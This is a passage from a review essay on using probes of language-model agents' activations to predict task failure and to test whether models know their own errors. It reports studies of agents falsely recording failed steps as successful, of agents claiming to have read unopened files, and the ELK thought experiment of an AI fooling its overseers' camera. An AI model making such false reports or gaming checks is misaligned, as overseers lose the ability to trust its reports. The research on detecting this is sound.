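In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) wanted to find the step at which a run goes wrong. In one of their examples, an agent in ALFWorld has to put a toilet roll next to the toilet. It sensibly goes to the toilet and searches the shelves, but then decides that the roll is in a drawer that doesn't exist.

To label a step, they let the agent continue from that point several times and average the final rewards, so a step that usually leads to success gets a high value. They then use conformal prediction to compare this value with those of other steps already labeled as successful or failing.

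Suppose there are 19 known successful steps and 19 known failing steps, and a new step has a value of 0.2. If none of the successful steps has a value that low, the new step's p-value for success is (0 + 1)/(19 + 1) = 0.05. If seven of the failing steps have a value of 0.2 or more, its p-value for failure is (7 + 1)/(19 + 1) = 0.4. With the threshold at 0.1, the new step fits the failing steps but not the successful ones, so the rule labels it a failure. The rule keeps each kind of labelling error below 10% if the new steps come from the same distribution as the known ones. A step that fits both groups, or neither, gets no label.

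Kaur and colleagues applied this to Llama-2-7B, an old model they had trained on expert demonstrations, and fitted a separate linear probe for each step and layer. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, the probes were 83% to 100% accurate on familiar kinds of task. On unfamiliar kinds, accuracy was 73% to 100%, except for one result of 50%. In ALFWorld, accuracy was 60% to 95%. The researchers suggest that the probes did better in ScienceWorld because it rewards intermediate goals, which makes the step values more precise.

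The test sets seem to have been very small. Every ALFWorld accuracy is a multiple of 5%, as one would expect with about 20 examples per step. The sets may be small because the labelling rule discarded the borderline steps, which would also have made the remaining steps easier to classify. Kaur and colleagues don't compare the probes with a baseline that always guesses the more common label. The ScienceWorld tables also seem to contain a mix-up, since they give one probe an accuracy of 100% and an F1-score of 0.67, which is impossible.

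Steering the agent by adding the success direction to its activations once, at the third step, raised its accuracy in ScienceWorld by 1.1%. Taking the best of several attempts raised it by 2.8%, and two kinds of further training raised it by 4.2% and 6.8%. The direction may influence what the agent does, but an effect this small is weak evidence of that.

Researchers can label steps more directly in coding tasks, because they can run the tests after every edit. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) did this in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* for 22,714 runs of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, on real software problems. The median run had 52 steps and two edits. For every version of the program, the researchers recorded whether it parsed, whether it passed the benchmark's tests, whether it failed fewer tests than at the start, and whether it broke a test that had passed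 before.

Probes could predict all four properties. The best AUROC for predicting whether the tests pass was 0.83 for Qwen and 0.73 for Laguna on the easier benchmark. Probes worked best in the middle layers, and those trained on one benchmark also worked on the other. They could also predict the state of the program after later edits, better than chance up to about 25 steps ahead. Silva and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents represent programs they have not yet written.

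Position in the run could explain part of this result. Every position before the agent's first edit has the label "fails the tests", because the program still contains the original bug. A probe that only detected how far the run had progressed would therefore beat chance. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, which used some of the same runs, activations predicted the length of the run so far almost perfectly (R² up to 0.98). Silva and colleagues found no signal when they trained probes on shuffled labels, but that control doesn't rule out an effect of position.

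### Predicting failure from the first steps

An agent that is going to fail wastes computation until it stops, so developers have a practical reason to predict failure early. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, tested early prediction with three models of 1.7 to 7 billion weights on WebShop and on TextCraft, a crafting game played in text. After each of the first six rounds, they used a linear probe on the activation at the end of the agent's action to estimate the chance of failure.

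A predictor that used only observable behaviour, such as token probabilities, the amount of text and the number of error messages, was barely better than chance in the first round. The probes were at least as good in that round as this predictor was at its best, two or three rounds later, when more than a third of the runs had finished. Adding the behavioural features to the probe didn't help.

Each check that can stop a run early adds to the risk of stopping one that would have succeeded. If two checks each let 98% of successful runs continue, as few as 96% may pass both. Ruan and colleagues therefore chose the thresholds for all six rounds together, aiming to let 90% of successful runs finish. This reduced the amount of generated text by 25% to 60%, depending on the model and environment.

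The result is quite different when the comparison covers only repeated attempts at the same task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* tested this with Silva and colleagues' two agents, which had attempted each task ten times. After one to ten turns, linear probes distinguished successful attempts from failed ones with an average AUROC of 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. For Laguna, the data ruled out an AUROC above about 0.55. Across runs from different tasks, three simple measures of length beat the best Laguna probe by 0.03 to 0.09.

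The two studies used different agents and tasks, so one doesn't refute the other. Ruan and colleagues kept each probe's test tasks out of its training data, but a probe can still learn general features of hard tasks.

The signal within a task may also depend on how far the run has progressed and how capable the agent is. On coding runs by older Llama models, predictors based on observable behaviour scored 0.509 after one turn and 0.598 after ten. On a benchmark with 17 agents, the same kind of predictor scored 0.832 for the weakest agent but 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. If probes on activations show the same pattern, results from small models will make frontier agents' failures look more predictable than they are.

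### Wrong and missing tool calls

Some researchers predict whether a single tool call is correct, which can be labeled immediately. *MICE for CATs* (2025) decodes text from each intermediate layer, as if that layer were the last, and measures how similar the text is to the model's actual output. A classifier uses these similarities to estimate whether the tool call is correct. On Llama 3 models, the method matched or beat the baselines on a variant of expected calibration error, and it also worked for tools it had not seen in training.

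Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, trained a small neural network to predict whether a tool call differs from a reference answer, using final-layer activations at the tool's name, its arguments and the closing bracket. Their alternative was to ask the model three times and check whether the calls agree.

| | Accuracy if every call counts as correct | Classifier accuracy | Agreement accuracy | Wrong calls the classifier caught | Wrong calls agreement caught |
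|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 86% | 95% | 53% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 73% | 94% | 61% | 73% |
| Qwen-7B | 83% | 74% | 94% | 62% | 45% |

The agreement check was more accurate than the classifier for all three models, though it takes several times as much computation. For Qwen, the classifier was less accurate than assuming that every call was correct, and about two-thirds of its alarms were false. The classifier's detailed results for GPT-OSS and Llama may be too high, because Healy and colleagues set aside 60% of the calls for training but report these results on all 2,411 calls, which may include the training examples.

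An agent can also fail by not calling a tool at all. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, trained probes to predict, just before each step, whether the step needs a tool. The probes were 75.3% accurate for GPT-OSS-20B and 71.4% for Gemma 3 27B, where guessing would be right about half the time. These probes used sparse features, which are easier to interpret than raw activations, but probes on the raw activations were more accurate on the same data.

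In a replay of 760 recorded conversations, GPT-OSS skipped the tool call in 34.2% of the steps that needed one. The probe flagged about three quarters of these skipped calls, close to its success rate on all steps that needed a tool. So when the agent skipped a call, its activations usually contained a signal that the call was needed. The probe also wrongly flagged 23% of the steps that needed no tool. The signal may come from the wording of the request, which can be read without a probe.

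### A probe against the decision that the task is done

The most relevant experiment for deciding whether an agent left out a failure that a probe detects would score the probe and the agent's own completion claim on the same runs. No 2026 study seems to do this. The closest is *Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026), which studies small decision models. A decision model reads the goal, the agent's record of what it has done and the current state of the environment, then chooses the agent's next move from a fixed list of options such as "continue" or "complete". When it chooses "complete", it in effect declares the task done, but usually another model did the work and wrote the record.

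The researchers built 6,175 test cases in which a step had either worked or failed. In one type of case, the agent's record listed the step as successful although the environment showed that it had failed. For instance, the record listed Wi-Fi as turned on while the phone's screen showed it off. The decision models still declared success, moved on or bought the product in 53% to 100% of these cases, depending on the model and environment.

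They then compared three ways of detecting that a step had failed: the probability the model gave the "complete" option, its answer to an added question asking whether the step had worked, and a linear probe on its middle layers. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on steps that worked and the accuracy on steps that failed. Chance is 0.5.

| | Own decision | Direct question | Probe |
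|---|---|---|---|
| Phones, decider-4b | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Phones, Kev-4B | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Phones, decider-12b | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| ALFWorld, decider-4b | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| ALFWorld, Kev-4B | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| ALFWorld, decider-12b | 0.65 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| WebShop, decider-4b | 0.56 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| WebShop, Kev-4B | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| WebShop, decider-12b | 0.54 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

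The near-perfect probe scores in ALFWorld and WebShop are weak evidence of an internal signal, because a classifier that read only the text separated the cases perfectly. Failed steps there leave an obvious trace in the text, such as "Nothing happens." The phone cases are the better test, because the failure shows only in a long description of the screen. There the text classifier had an AUROC of 0.59, and the probes had 0.77 to 0.80. When every record claimed success, the probes still scored 0.74 to 0.79 on the phone cases, while the models' own decisions scored 0.51 to 0.61.

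To find out why the decision doesn't reflect the signal, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues copied activations between paired cases, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the difference in the decision this reproduced. In the 32-layer model they examined, copying at layer 24 reproduced 60% of the effect of the phone's screen state, but only 25% of the effect of the claim in the record. At layer 30, it reproduced 62% of the claim's effect. The evidence of failure was therefore available by layer 24, but the false claim outweighed it in the last layers.

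They also used the probe to veto "complete" decisions in running agents, after making 30% to 40% of the critical actions fail silently.

| Tasks completed | No check | Direct question | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated phone | 77.2% | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| ALFWorld | 42.5% | 61.2% | 61.2% |
| WebShop | 8.5% | 7.0% | 13.5% |

In two of the three environments, asking the model directly worked as well as the probe, so the model could report what the probe detected when asked. In ALFWorld, vetoing decisions at random about as often as the probe did raised success to 58.2%, because most of the vetoed steps had in fact failed. The probe had to be trained on runs of the same agent. When the researchers trained it on the constructed test cases instead, it vetoed 95% of purchases in WebShop, and the agent completed only 2.5% of its tasks.

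## Self-knowledge or a measure of how hard the task is

A probe may predict failure by recognizing hard questions, much as a teacher can often tell from an exam paper which questions a student will get wrong. Activations encode in great detail what a question is about, so a probe trained on outcomes can learn that a model usually fails on obscure sports results or long proofs. It would then predict failure well even if the activations contained nothing about how the model was handling that particular question.

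Some earlier results fit this explanation. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that activations predicted a problem's difficulty for human students better than they predicted the model's own success. On trivia, a classifier that saw only the question's text outperformed Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' direction for five of six models. If difficulty is the whole explanation, the probe detects only that the task resembles those that models of this kind get wrong, which any competent reader could also recognize.

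Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, turn the dispute into something measurable. They treat the activation h for a question as a mixture of two parts:

h ≈ z_public ⊕ z_private

Public information is whatever any model could extract from the question, such as its topic, its type and the names in it. Private information is specific to one model, for example whether it retrieved the fact it needs. Privileged knowledge is private information that predicts whether the model's answer will be right.

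The researchers compare two probes to separate self-knowledge from task difficulty, because nobody can do so by inspecting the vector. A self-probe uses the activations of the model whose answers it predicts. An external probe uses another model's activations on the same question. Both are trained on the same labels, which record whether the first model answered correctly. If the self-probe does better, the first model's activations may contain information about its answers that the other model's activations lack.

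An external probe can still learn a lot about the model it predicts. For example, a probe trained on Gemma's results can learn that Gemma is weak on history. This knowledge counts as public because anyone with a record of Gemma's answers could learn it too.

### How much the question alone predicts

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, trained a classifier to predict which questions LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly, using vectors from a sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector. The encoder has 22.7 million weights, which makes it about 350 times smaller than LLaMA. It stores few facts and has no access to LLaMA's activations, so the classifier's score should reflect the question alone.

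The researchers then looked for shortcuts in the question sets. In ParaRel, a set of short factual prompts, the only accepted answer for Daniel Bernoulli's field of work is "physics", though he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A predictor can learn that answers to questions about someone's field of work tend to be marked wrong. On Mintaka, a trivia set, LLaMA was right on 73% of yes/no questions but only 40% of questions with numerical answers. They made harder versions by removing question types that are easy to guess, testing on topics absent from training, or both.

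| AUROC for predicting LLaMA-3-8B's correctness | Encoder, original | Probe on LLaMA, original | Encoder, harder version | Probe on LLaMA, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Mintaka | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| HotpotQA | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Explain (long answers) | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

On the original ParaRel, the encoder gets most of the way to the probe's score without any information about LLaMA, so an AUROC of 0.89 on that set is much less impressive than it looks. The probe still leads by 0.07 to 0.18 on the harder versions, and its lead is larger than before on three of the four sets.

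Seo and colleagues attribute the remaining lead to the model's self-awareness. This explanation depends on the tiny encoder capturing all the public information. The encoder can probably distinguish a history question from a science question, but it may not detect that a particular historical figure is obscure, or that a question requires three separate facts. A larger outside model could detect these things, so some of the remaining lead may also come from public information.

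The model's own token probabilities carried over well to new topics. The researchers told LLaMA to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. This average scored 0.73 and 0.76 on the harder versions of ParaRel and Mintaka, slightly above the probe. A single number can encode little about a question's topic, so the researchers take it to reflect the model more than the question. But an obscure name might lower this number in most models, so it may also reflect how hard the question is.

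### One predictor for many models

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two similarly capable models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. When the predictors could see the answers they were judging, Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did. Qwen also answers more of the questions correctly (83.5% against 78.3%), which makes it better at recognizing whether an answer is right.

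To remove that advantage, the researchers hid the answers. Llama then predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. The researchers conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. But Llama answers 78.3% of these questions correctly, so predicting "correct" every time would have been about as accurate. The similar scores may mean only that neither model learned much from the questions.

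Their other main result is harder to dismiss. They trained one Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models and compared it with eight predictors, each trained on one model's record. The shared predictor had a higher AUROC for every model, by 0.041 on average. For Gemma3-27B it scored 0.865, compared with 0.811 for the predictor trained only on Gemma. The shared predictor was trained on about eight times as many examples, but most came from other models, and those could help only if different models tend to fail in similar ways. We would expect this if the difficulty explanation is right, although the result doesn't rule out a smaller private signal in each model.

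### Confident errors

A third sceptical study examines what the internal signal consists of. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* sorts a model's factual errors by how the model produced them. A model might wrongly say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it strongly associates him with the city. It might also say that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, without any such association.

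To tell these cases apart, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed. If an error depended on the name more than the average correct answer did, they called it an associated hallucination. Of LLaMA-3-8B's 8,787 errors, 1,406 were associated hallucinations. They then tested how well several signals distinguished each kind of error from correct answers.

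| AUROC, LLaMA-3-8B | Associated errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The probes mostly detect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, true or false. The subject's page views, which don't depend on the model's activations, predict the errors made without such recall nearly as well as the probes do. So even a probe with an AUROC of 0.93 may mostly measure how famous the subject is.

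Associated errors overlap with correct answers partly by definition, since the researchers selected errors that depend on the subject in the way correct answers do. The probes still did better than chance on these errors, while page views did not, so the model may have some private information. But that information is weak in the cases where a warning would be most useful. An agent that wrongly applies a familiar fix may look much the same internally as one that applies it correctly.

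### Probes on another model's activations

Ashuach and colleagues argue that the sceptics' comparisons could hide a private signal. They tested Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two sets of mathematics problems (MATH and GSM1K). They recorded activations at the last token of each question, in every fifth layer, and fitted linear probes. For each model, the outsiders were the other two models and an embedding model of similar size, which turns text into vectors and writes no answers.

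On the full test sets, the self-probes had no consistent advantage. Gemma's self-probe was slightly better than the best external probe on factual questions, but Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models. This suggests that Gemma represents questions better in general rather than having special access to itself.

The models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. Any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. Suppose Llama's activations contain a private signal that perfectly predicts whether Llama will be right. That signal would also correctly predict whether Gemma will be right on about 80% of factual questions. An external probe can therefore use Llama's private signal as a stand-in for Gemma's, and it may do as well as a probe on Gemma's own activations even if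 both models have privileged knowledge.

So the researchers also scored the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The table shows the self-probe's lead over the best external probe, averaged over layers, in a version of the experiment that adds the larger Qwen-3-32B.

| Self-probe's lead (AUROC) | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Qwen-3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
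| Mintaka, all questions | +0.017 | +0.002 | −0.005 | −0.014 |
| Mintaka, disagreements | +0.023 | +0.032 | +0.016 | 0.000 |
| TriviaQA, all questions | +0.018 | 0.000 | −0.010 | −0.010 |
| TriviaQA, disagreements | +0.034 | +0.018 | +0.015 | +0.022 |
| HotpotQA, all questions | +0.021 | −0.012 | −0.007 | −0.006 |
| HotpotQA, disagreements | +0.025 | +0.020 | +0.015 | +0.015 |
| MATH, disagreements | −0.010 | −0.011 | −0.004 | −0.009 |

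Among the disagreements, the self-probes do better on almost all the factual sets but not on mathematics. Their advantage on the factual sets is near zero in the early layers, appears about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network, and grows with depth. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that this advantage reflects retrieval from memory, which differs between models, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends on its structure, which any model can recognize.

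The reported factual advantage of about 5% is the share of the distance between the best external probe's score and a perfect score that the self-probe closes. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the lead of 0.034 is 6.8% of that distance, so the best external probe scored 0.5, which is chance, and the self-probe scored only about 0.53. The same calculation for the three smaller models puts their self-probes between about 0.50 and 0.57 on factual disagreements, compared with 0.74 to 0.80 on all questions. At the best layer the lead reaches 0.081, but the self-probes still score below 0.6.

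### Why the probes were not retrained

Ashuach and colleagues trained every probe on all kinds of questions and used the disagreements only for scoring. Whenever the two models disagree, Llama being right means that Gemma is wrong. If they had trained only on the disagreements, the external probe, which reads Llama's activations, could have scored well on Gemma by learning to predict Llama's success and reversing the answer.

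This choice creates the opposite bias, however. A probe trained on all questions learns to treat signs of Llama's success as signs of Gemma's, which is correct 80% of the time. When the two models disagree, it is always wrong, so Llama's private signal pushes the external probe towards the wrong answer. The self-probe's lead therefore comes partly from Gemma's private signal helping it and partly from Llama's private signal hurting the external probe.

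The lead is still evidence of private information, because without any, both probes would have only public features and neither should do better. But it probably overstates how much better a model's own activations predict its correctness. Ashuach and colleagues respond to a related worry, that disagreements are just harder questions, by arguing that difficulty should hurt both probes equally. Their argument doesn't address this bias, because it affects only the external probe.

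The external probes' large leads on the GSM1K mathematics problems are uncertain because there are only 142 to 216 disagreements for each pair of the smaller models. MATH, with more than 2,500 per pair, is better evidence that the self-probes had no advantage.

The study also reduced factual questions to their names and nouns. Probes on the model's activations for this reduced text kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance, so familiarity with the names in a question accounts for much of the signal. That familiarity could be shared across models, because famous names are familiar to all of them, or specific to one model, because each has learned different facts.

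All these activations were recorded before the model wrote its answer, so the results don't show whether a model's activations contain private information about an answer it has just given or a run it has just finished. The experiments also didn't test code. A private signal that raises AUROC from 0.50 to 0.53 would be of little use as a warning.

Experiments on whether models predict their own behaviour better than other models do have also produced conflicting results. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one experiment in which a model fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour outperformed a second model trained on the same behaviour, and another in which models' grammar judgements tracked their own probabilities no better than other models' judgements did. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict how changes to a prompt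 would affect their answers, but each predicted its own answers no better than the other model did when trained on the same data. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models their own measured record and asked them to predict their behaviour. Their predictions correlated at 0.19 with what they did, compared with 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same record.

### Agents that attempt the same task many times

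Difficulty can't explain why some of an agent's attempts at a task succeed and others fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* illustrates this with two tasks from Django, a framework for building websites. An agent solved one task in nine of ten attempts and the other in only one of ten. A predictor that ignores what happens during each attempt, and puts the chance of failure at 10% for every attempt at the easy task and 90% for every attempt at the hard one, would have an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts. Among attempts at the same task, its AUROC would be 0.5 because they all get the same score.

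The effect is just as strong across 80,036 coding runs by three Llama 3 models. A predictor given only the model's failure rate on its other attempts at the same task had an AUROC of 0.945, while published AUROCs for systems that do observe the runs range from 0.85 to 0.94. Nearly all the pairs of successful and failed runs used to calculate such a score come from different tasks or different models, so the score hardly depends on whether a predictor can distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task.

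A probe on activations could predict success just by picking up how hard the task is. In this study, probes could identify which code repository an agent was working on with an AUROC of up to 1.00, and some repositories are harder than others. Among attempts at the same task, probes on early steps predicted success at chance or barely above it. Information about the particular attempt builds up later. For the same two agents, a predictor based on visible behaviour reached 0.656 on complete runs. The study didn't test probes beyond the tenth turn, and a probe at the end of a run, when the agent is writing its report, might do better.

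### Another reader of the same transcript

A probe that can tell successful attempts from failed ones at the same task may still be relying only on information in the transcript, such as error messages, repeated commands and the agent's own remarks. To test whether the probe has found anything private to the agent, the control is to have a different reader judge the attempts from the same transcripts.

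Simple readers can already do well at detecting false claims of success, as Advani's word-count classifier and the fresh judge in RUIBench did. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes a system that predicts the outcome of an unfinished run from text alone. It uses a general text encoder to turn each action and each environment response into a vector, then checks whether the run is closer to successful or failed examples of the same task.

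*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested whether probes on an agent's activations could tell if a given file was locked, which the transcript determines exactly. The probes on Qwen3-8B had a balanced accuracy of 0.79, and a word-frequency classifier had 0.77, a difference that could be due to chance. Both did much worse when the lock had changed several turns earlier, while a program that replayed the history made no mistakes. The activations were thus a less complete record of the run than the transcript.

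In the phone cases that Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues built, probes on activations clearly beat a simple text classifier. But the three probed models were reading a record of another agent's steps, and the probes worked about equally well on all three. The probes were therefore external to the agent that acted, and the signal they shared looks like information in the record that a capable reader can extract.

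A word-frequency classifier is therefore too weak a control. A probe may beat it only because the probe uses a language model's activations, which encode the meaning of the text. Mammen and colleagues compared their probes with the coding agents' own token probabilities, but not with the predictions of any outside reader of the transcripts.

### Auditing an agent with another model's probabilities

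Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, used a more capable outside reader. They treated the agents' internals as inaccessible and ran a second, open model, usually Qwen3-32B, alongside each agent. This surrogate receives the conversation, the tool descriptions and the agent's proposed action. It has no access to the agent's activations or token probabilities, and needs no training.

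The surrogate can score an action in several ways:

- Verdict: the surrogate answers whether the action is correct, and the score is the probability it gives to "yes" as opposed to "no".
- Teacher forcing: the score is the probability the surrogate gives to the values that the agent filled in.
- Request contrast: the score is the log-probability of those values with the user's request in view, minus their log-probability with the request hidden.
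- Tool competition: the score reflects whether the surrogate prefers the agent's chosen tool to similar ones.

The request contrast corrects for values that are likely whatever the user asked for. Suppose an agent books a flight for one passenger on 14 March. If the surrogate gives "one passenger" a probability of 0.95 with the request and 0.90 without it, the natural logarithms of the two probabilities differ by 0.05. If it gives the date a probability of 0.9 with the request and 0.01 without it, they differ by 4.5. The request strongly supports the date but gives almost no support to the number of passengers.

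The agents are unnamed. A1 and A2 are two sizes of a closed model, B is a frontier open model, and C-120b and C-20b are two sizes of a model from another open family. The table compares the surrogate's verdict with the agent's stated confidence. For the coding problems, the surrogate was a larger open model from a different family than the agent.

| Task and agent | Surrogate's verdict (AUROC) | Agent's stated confidence (AUROC) |
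|---|---|---|
| Hard coding problems, A1 | 0.825 | 0.598 |
| AppWorld, A1 | 0.894 | 0.788 |
| AppWorld, A2 | 0.919 | 0.914 |
| Function calls, A1 | 0.733 | 0.703 |
| Function calls, A2 | 0.800 | 0.732 |
| Function calls, B | 0.665 | 0.656 |
| Function calls, C-120b | 0.739 | 0.740 |
| Function calls, C-20b | 0.755 | 0.747 |

The coding result is the most striking, but it comes from only 139 solutions. Over five other datasets with 2,439 actions, the verdict's average lead was 0.022 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.043). For the three agents other than A1 and A2, the verdict mostly tied with stated confidence on function calls. On another set of tool calls, the request contrast beat the stated confidence of all three by 0.07 to 0.28.

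The results depend heavily on the choice of score. When the user had left out a required detail, the verdict was near chance at 0.517. Teacher forcing can rank wrong actions above right ones, because a generic value may be more probable than the unusual one the user wanted. Researchers therefore need to check first, on labelled examples, whether a high score indicates a right or a wrong action. Zhao and colleagues also limit their claims to actions that a reader can judge from the text, which excludes a patch that fails only because of code the surrogate never saw.

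Even with these limits, the study weakens the inference that a probe has privileged knowledge if it beats an agent's stated confidence, since a smaller model with no access to the agent can also beat the stated confidence. Part of the advantage may come from how one extracts the agent's confidence. When the researchers asked Qwen3-32B to rate the same actions from 0 to 100, given the same evidence, the ratings had AUROCs 0.09 to 0.18 lower than its "yes" probabilities on five of six datasets.

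In another experiment, the agent received the surrogate's score after each step. On command-line tasks, where half the wrong steps in the benchmark's reference runs produced plausible output and no error message, agent A2's success rate rose from 39.9% to 51.8%. A random number in place of the score gave 44.0%. So the surrogate could supply useful information about the transcript that the agent was not acting on. On AppWorld, success rose from 59.5% to 73.1%, but a random number did just as well (72.7%), so the improvement there came from showing the agent a number, not from what the number meant.

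### The comparison that agents still lack

Whether the signal is private hardly matters for some false claims. When an agent reports reading files that it never opened, a careful reader can discover this from the transcript without a probe, but the report is just as misleading.

A private signal matters more when only a hidden test reveals the failure. If the agent's activations still predicted the failure better than another model could from the same text, that would be evidence that they contain information about the agent's own work, such as that it guessed at a specification even though the finished code looks deliberate.

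To test for this, researchers could take an open-weight agent that has attempted each task many times and feed its transcripts to a second model of similar ability. They would train a probe on each model's activations to predict whether the agent's attempts succeeded, then compare how well the probes separate successful from failed attempts at the same task. The second model would only process the agent's transcripts, so it would have no attempts of its own to confuse the comparison. Silva and colleagues' repeated runs already have the right structure, but no study seems to have made this comparison.

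## When information in the activations counts as knowledge

If researchers made that comparison and the probe on the agent's own activations did better, they would have found a signal of failure that another model reading the same transcript lacks. The agent still might not know that it failed. A botanist can learn about past droughts from a tree's rings, even though the tree knows nothing about them.

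If someone knows that the stove is on, we expect them to act on it, to tell us when we ask, and to give the same answer however we phrase the question. In a language model these can come apart, and researchers can test them separately. Information about a failure may be:

- **Decodable:** a trained classifier can predict the failure from the activations.
- **Used:** the model's later computation depends on the information, so changing it changes what the model writes or does.
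- **Reportable:** the model states it when someone asks.
- **Stable:** the same way of reading the activations works across phrasings, subjects and points in a run.

Most of the probing studies described so far show only that success is decodable.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

A thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) prompted much of the interest in what a model knows, as distinct from what it says. An AI system called the SmartVault guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show after any given sequence of actions. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge only the predicted video, and the system searches for actions whose video looks good. But a video can look good even though the diamond is gone, and the system may have worked out that it is gone while predicting the video.

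The problem is to train the system to answer "Is the diamond still there?" based on its own prediction of what happened. People can supply training answers only when they can tell whether the diamond is there. In those cases, a system that reports its own prediction (a direct translator) gives the same answers as one that reports what a person watching the video would believe (a human simulator). Their answers differ only when the video misleads people, so people can't supply the right answer.

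The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the original report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. One proposed fix was to reward answers that vary more, since a direct translator distinguishes situations that look alike on camera. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the system earns the reward by randomizing its answers.

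For a coding agent, the visible tests are like the camera and the hidden tests are like the diamond. A probe seems to avoid the problem because it doesn't depend on the agent's answers, but researchers then have to show that it detects what the model has worked out.

### Why decoding is weak evidence

A probe may do well because of its own capacity to learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from an older language model's activations. For a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorizing. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it did nearly as well on meaningless labels. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. Some success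 probes, such as the one Bui and colleagues trained on code, are also small neural networks.

Activations can also contain information that doesn't help with the model's task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some models saw only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help them. A probe could still identify the tense of new sentences from these models' activations with 78% to 83% accuracy, about the same as for models trained on mixed tenses (80% to 83%). Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with, since accuracy dropped to between 60% and 63% when the starting vectors were random. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) presents such results as a reason to doubt claims that a property affects a model's behavior just because a probe can detect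 it.

A probe may also detect something that only correlates with the property of interest. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's truth probes on a model with 33 billion weights. The probes were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts, a topic absent from their training data. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy was 37% to 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned something that correlates with truth in sentences without a "not". Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that would fit the training data just as well, such as being true and easy to verify online, or being commonly believed.

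They also give an analogy that applies directly to success probes. Someone forecasts share prices accurately by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are not his beliefs.

A success probe learns from outcomes, so it can predict failures that the agent itself doesn't represent. For example, an agent might usually mishandle time zones while its activations represent its time-zone code as correct. If the activations also show that the task involves time zones, the probe can learn to predict failure. That prediction would be right about the run, but it wouldn't match what the agent represents. A probe that accurately read the agent's beliefs would predict success here, and would have a lower AUROC as a result.

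### Criteria for belief

Some researchers doubt that a language model can know anything. Levinstein and Herrmann discuss an argument by Murray Shanahan, who holds that a bare language model contains knowledge only as an encyclopedia does, because it only predicts which words follow others. They reply that a system's training objective doesn't settle how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in many areas because doing so helps them reproduce. A model might likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text, and whether it does is largely an empirical question.

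In a later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the same two philosophers propose criteria for treating something in the activations as a belief. Economists can elicit people's beliefs by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a model cannot receive money and might not care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look inside the model for a representation that meets four conditions:

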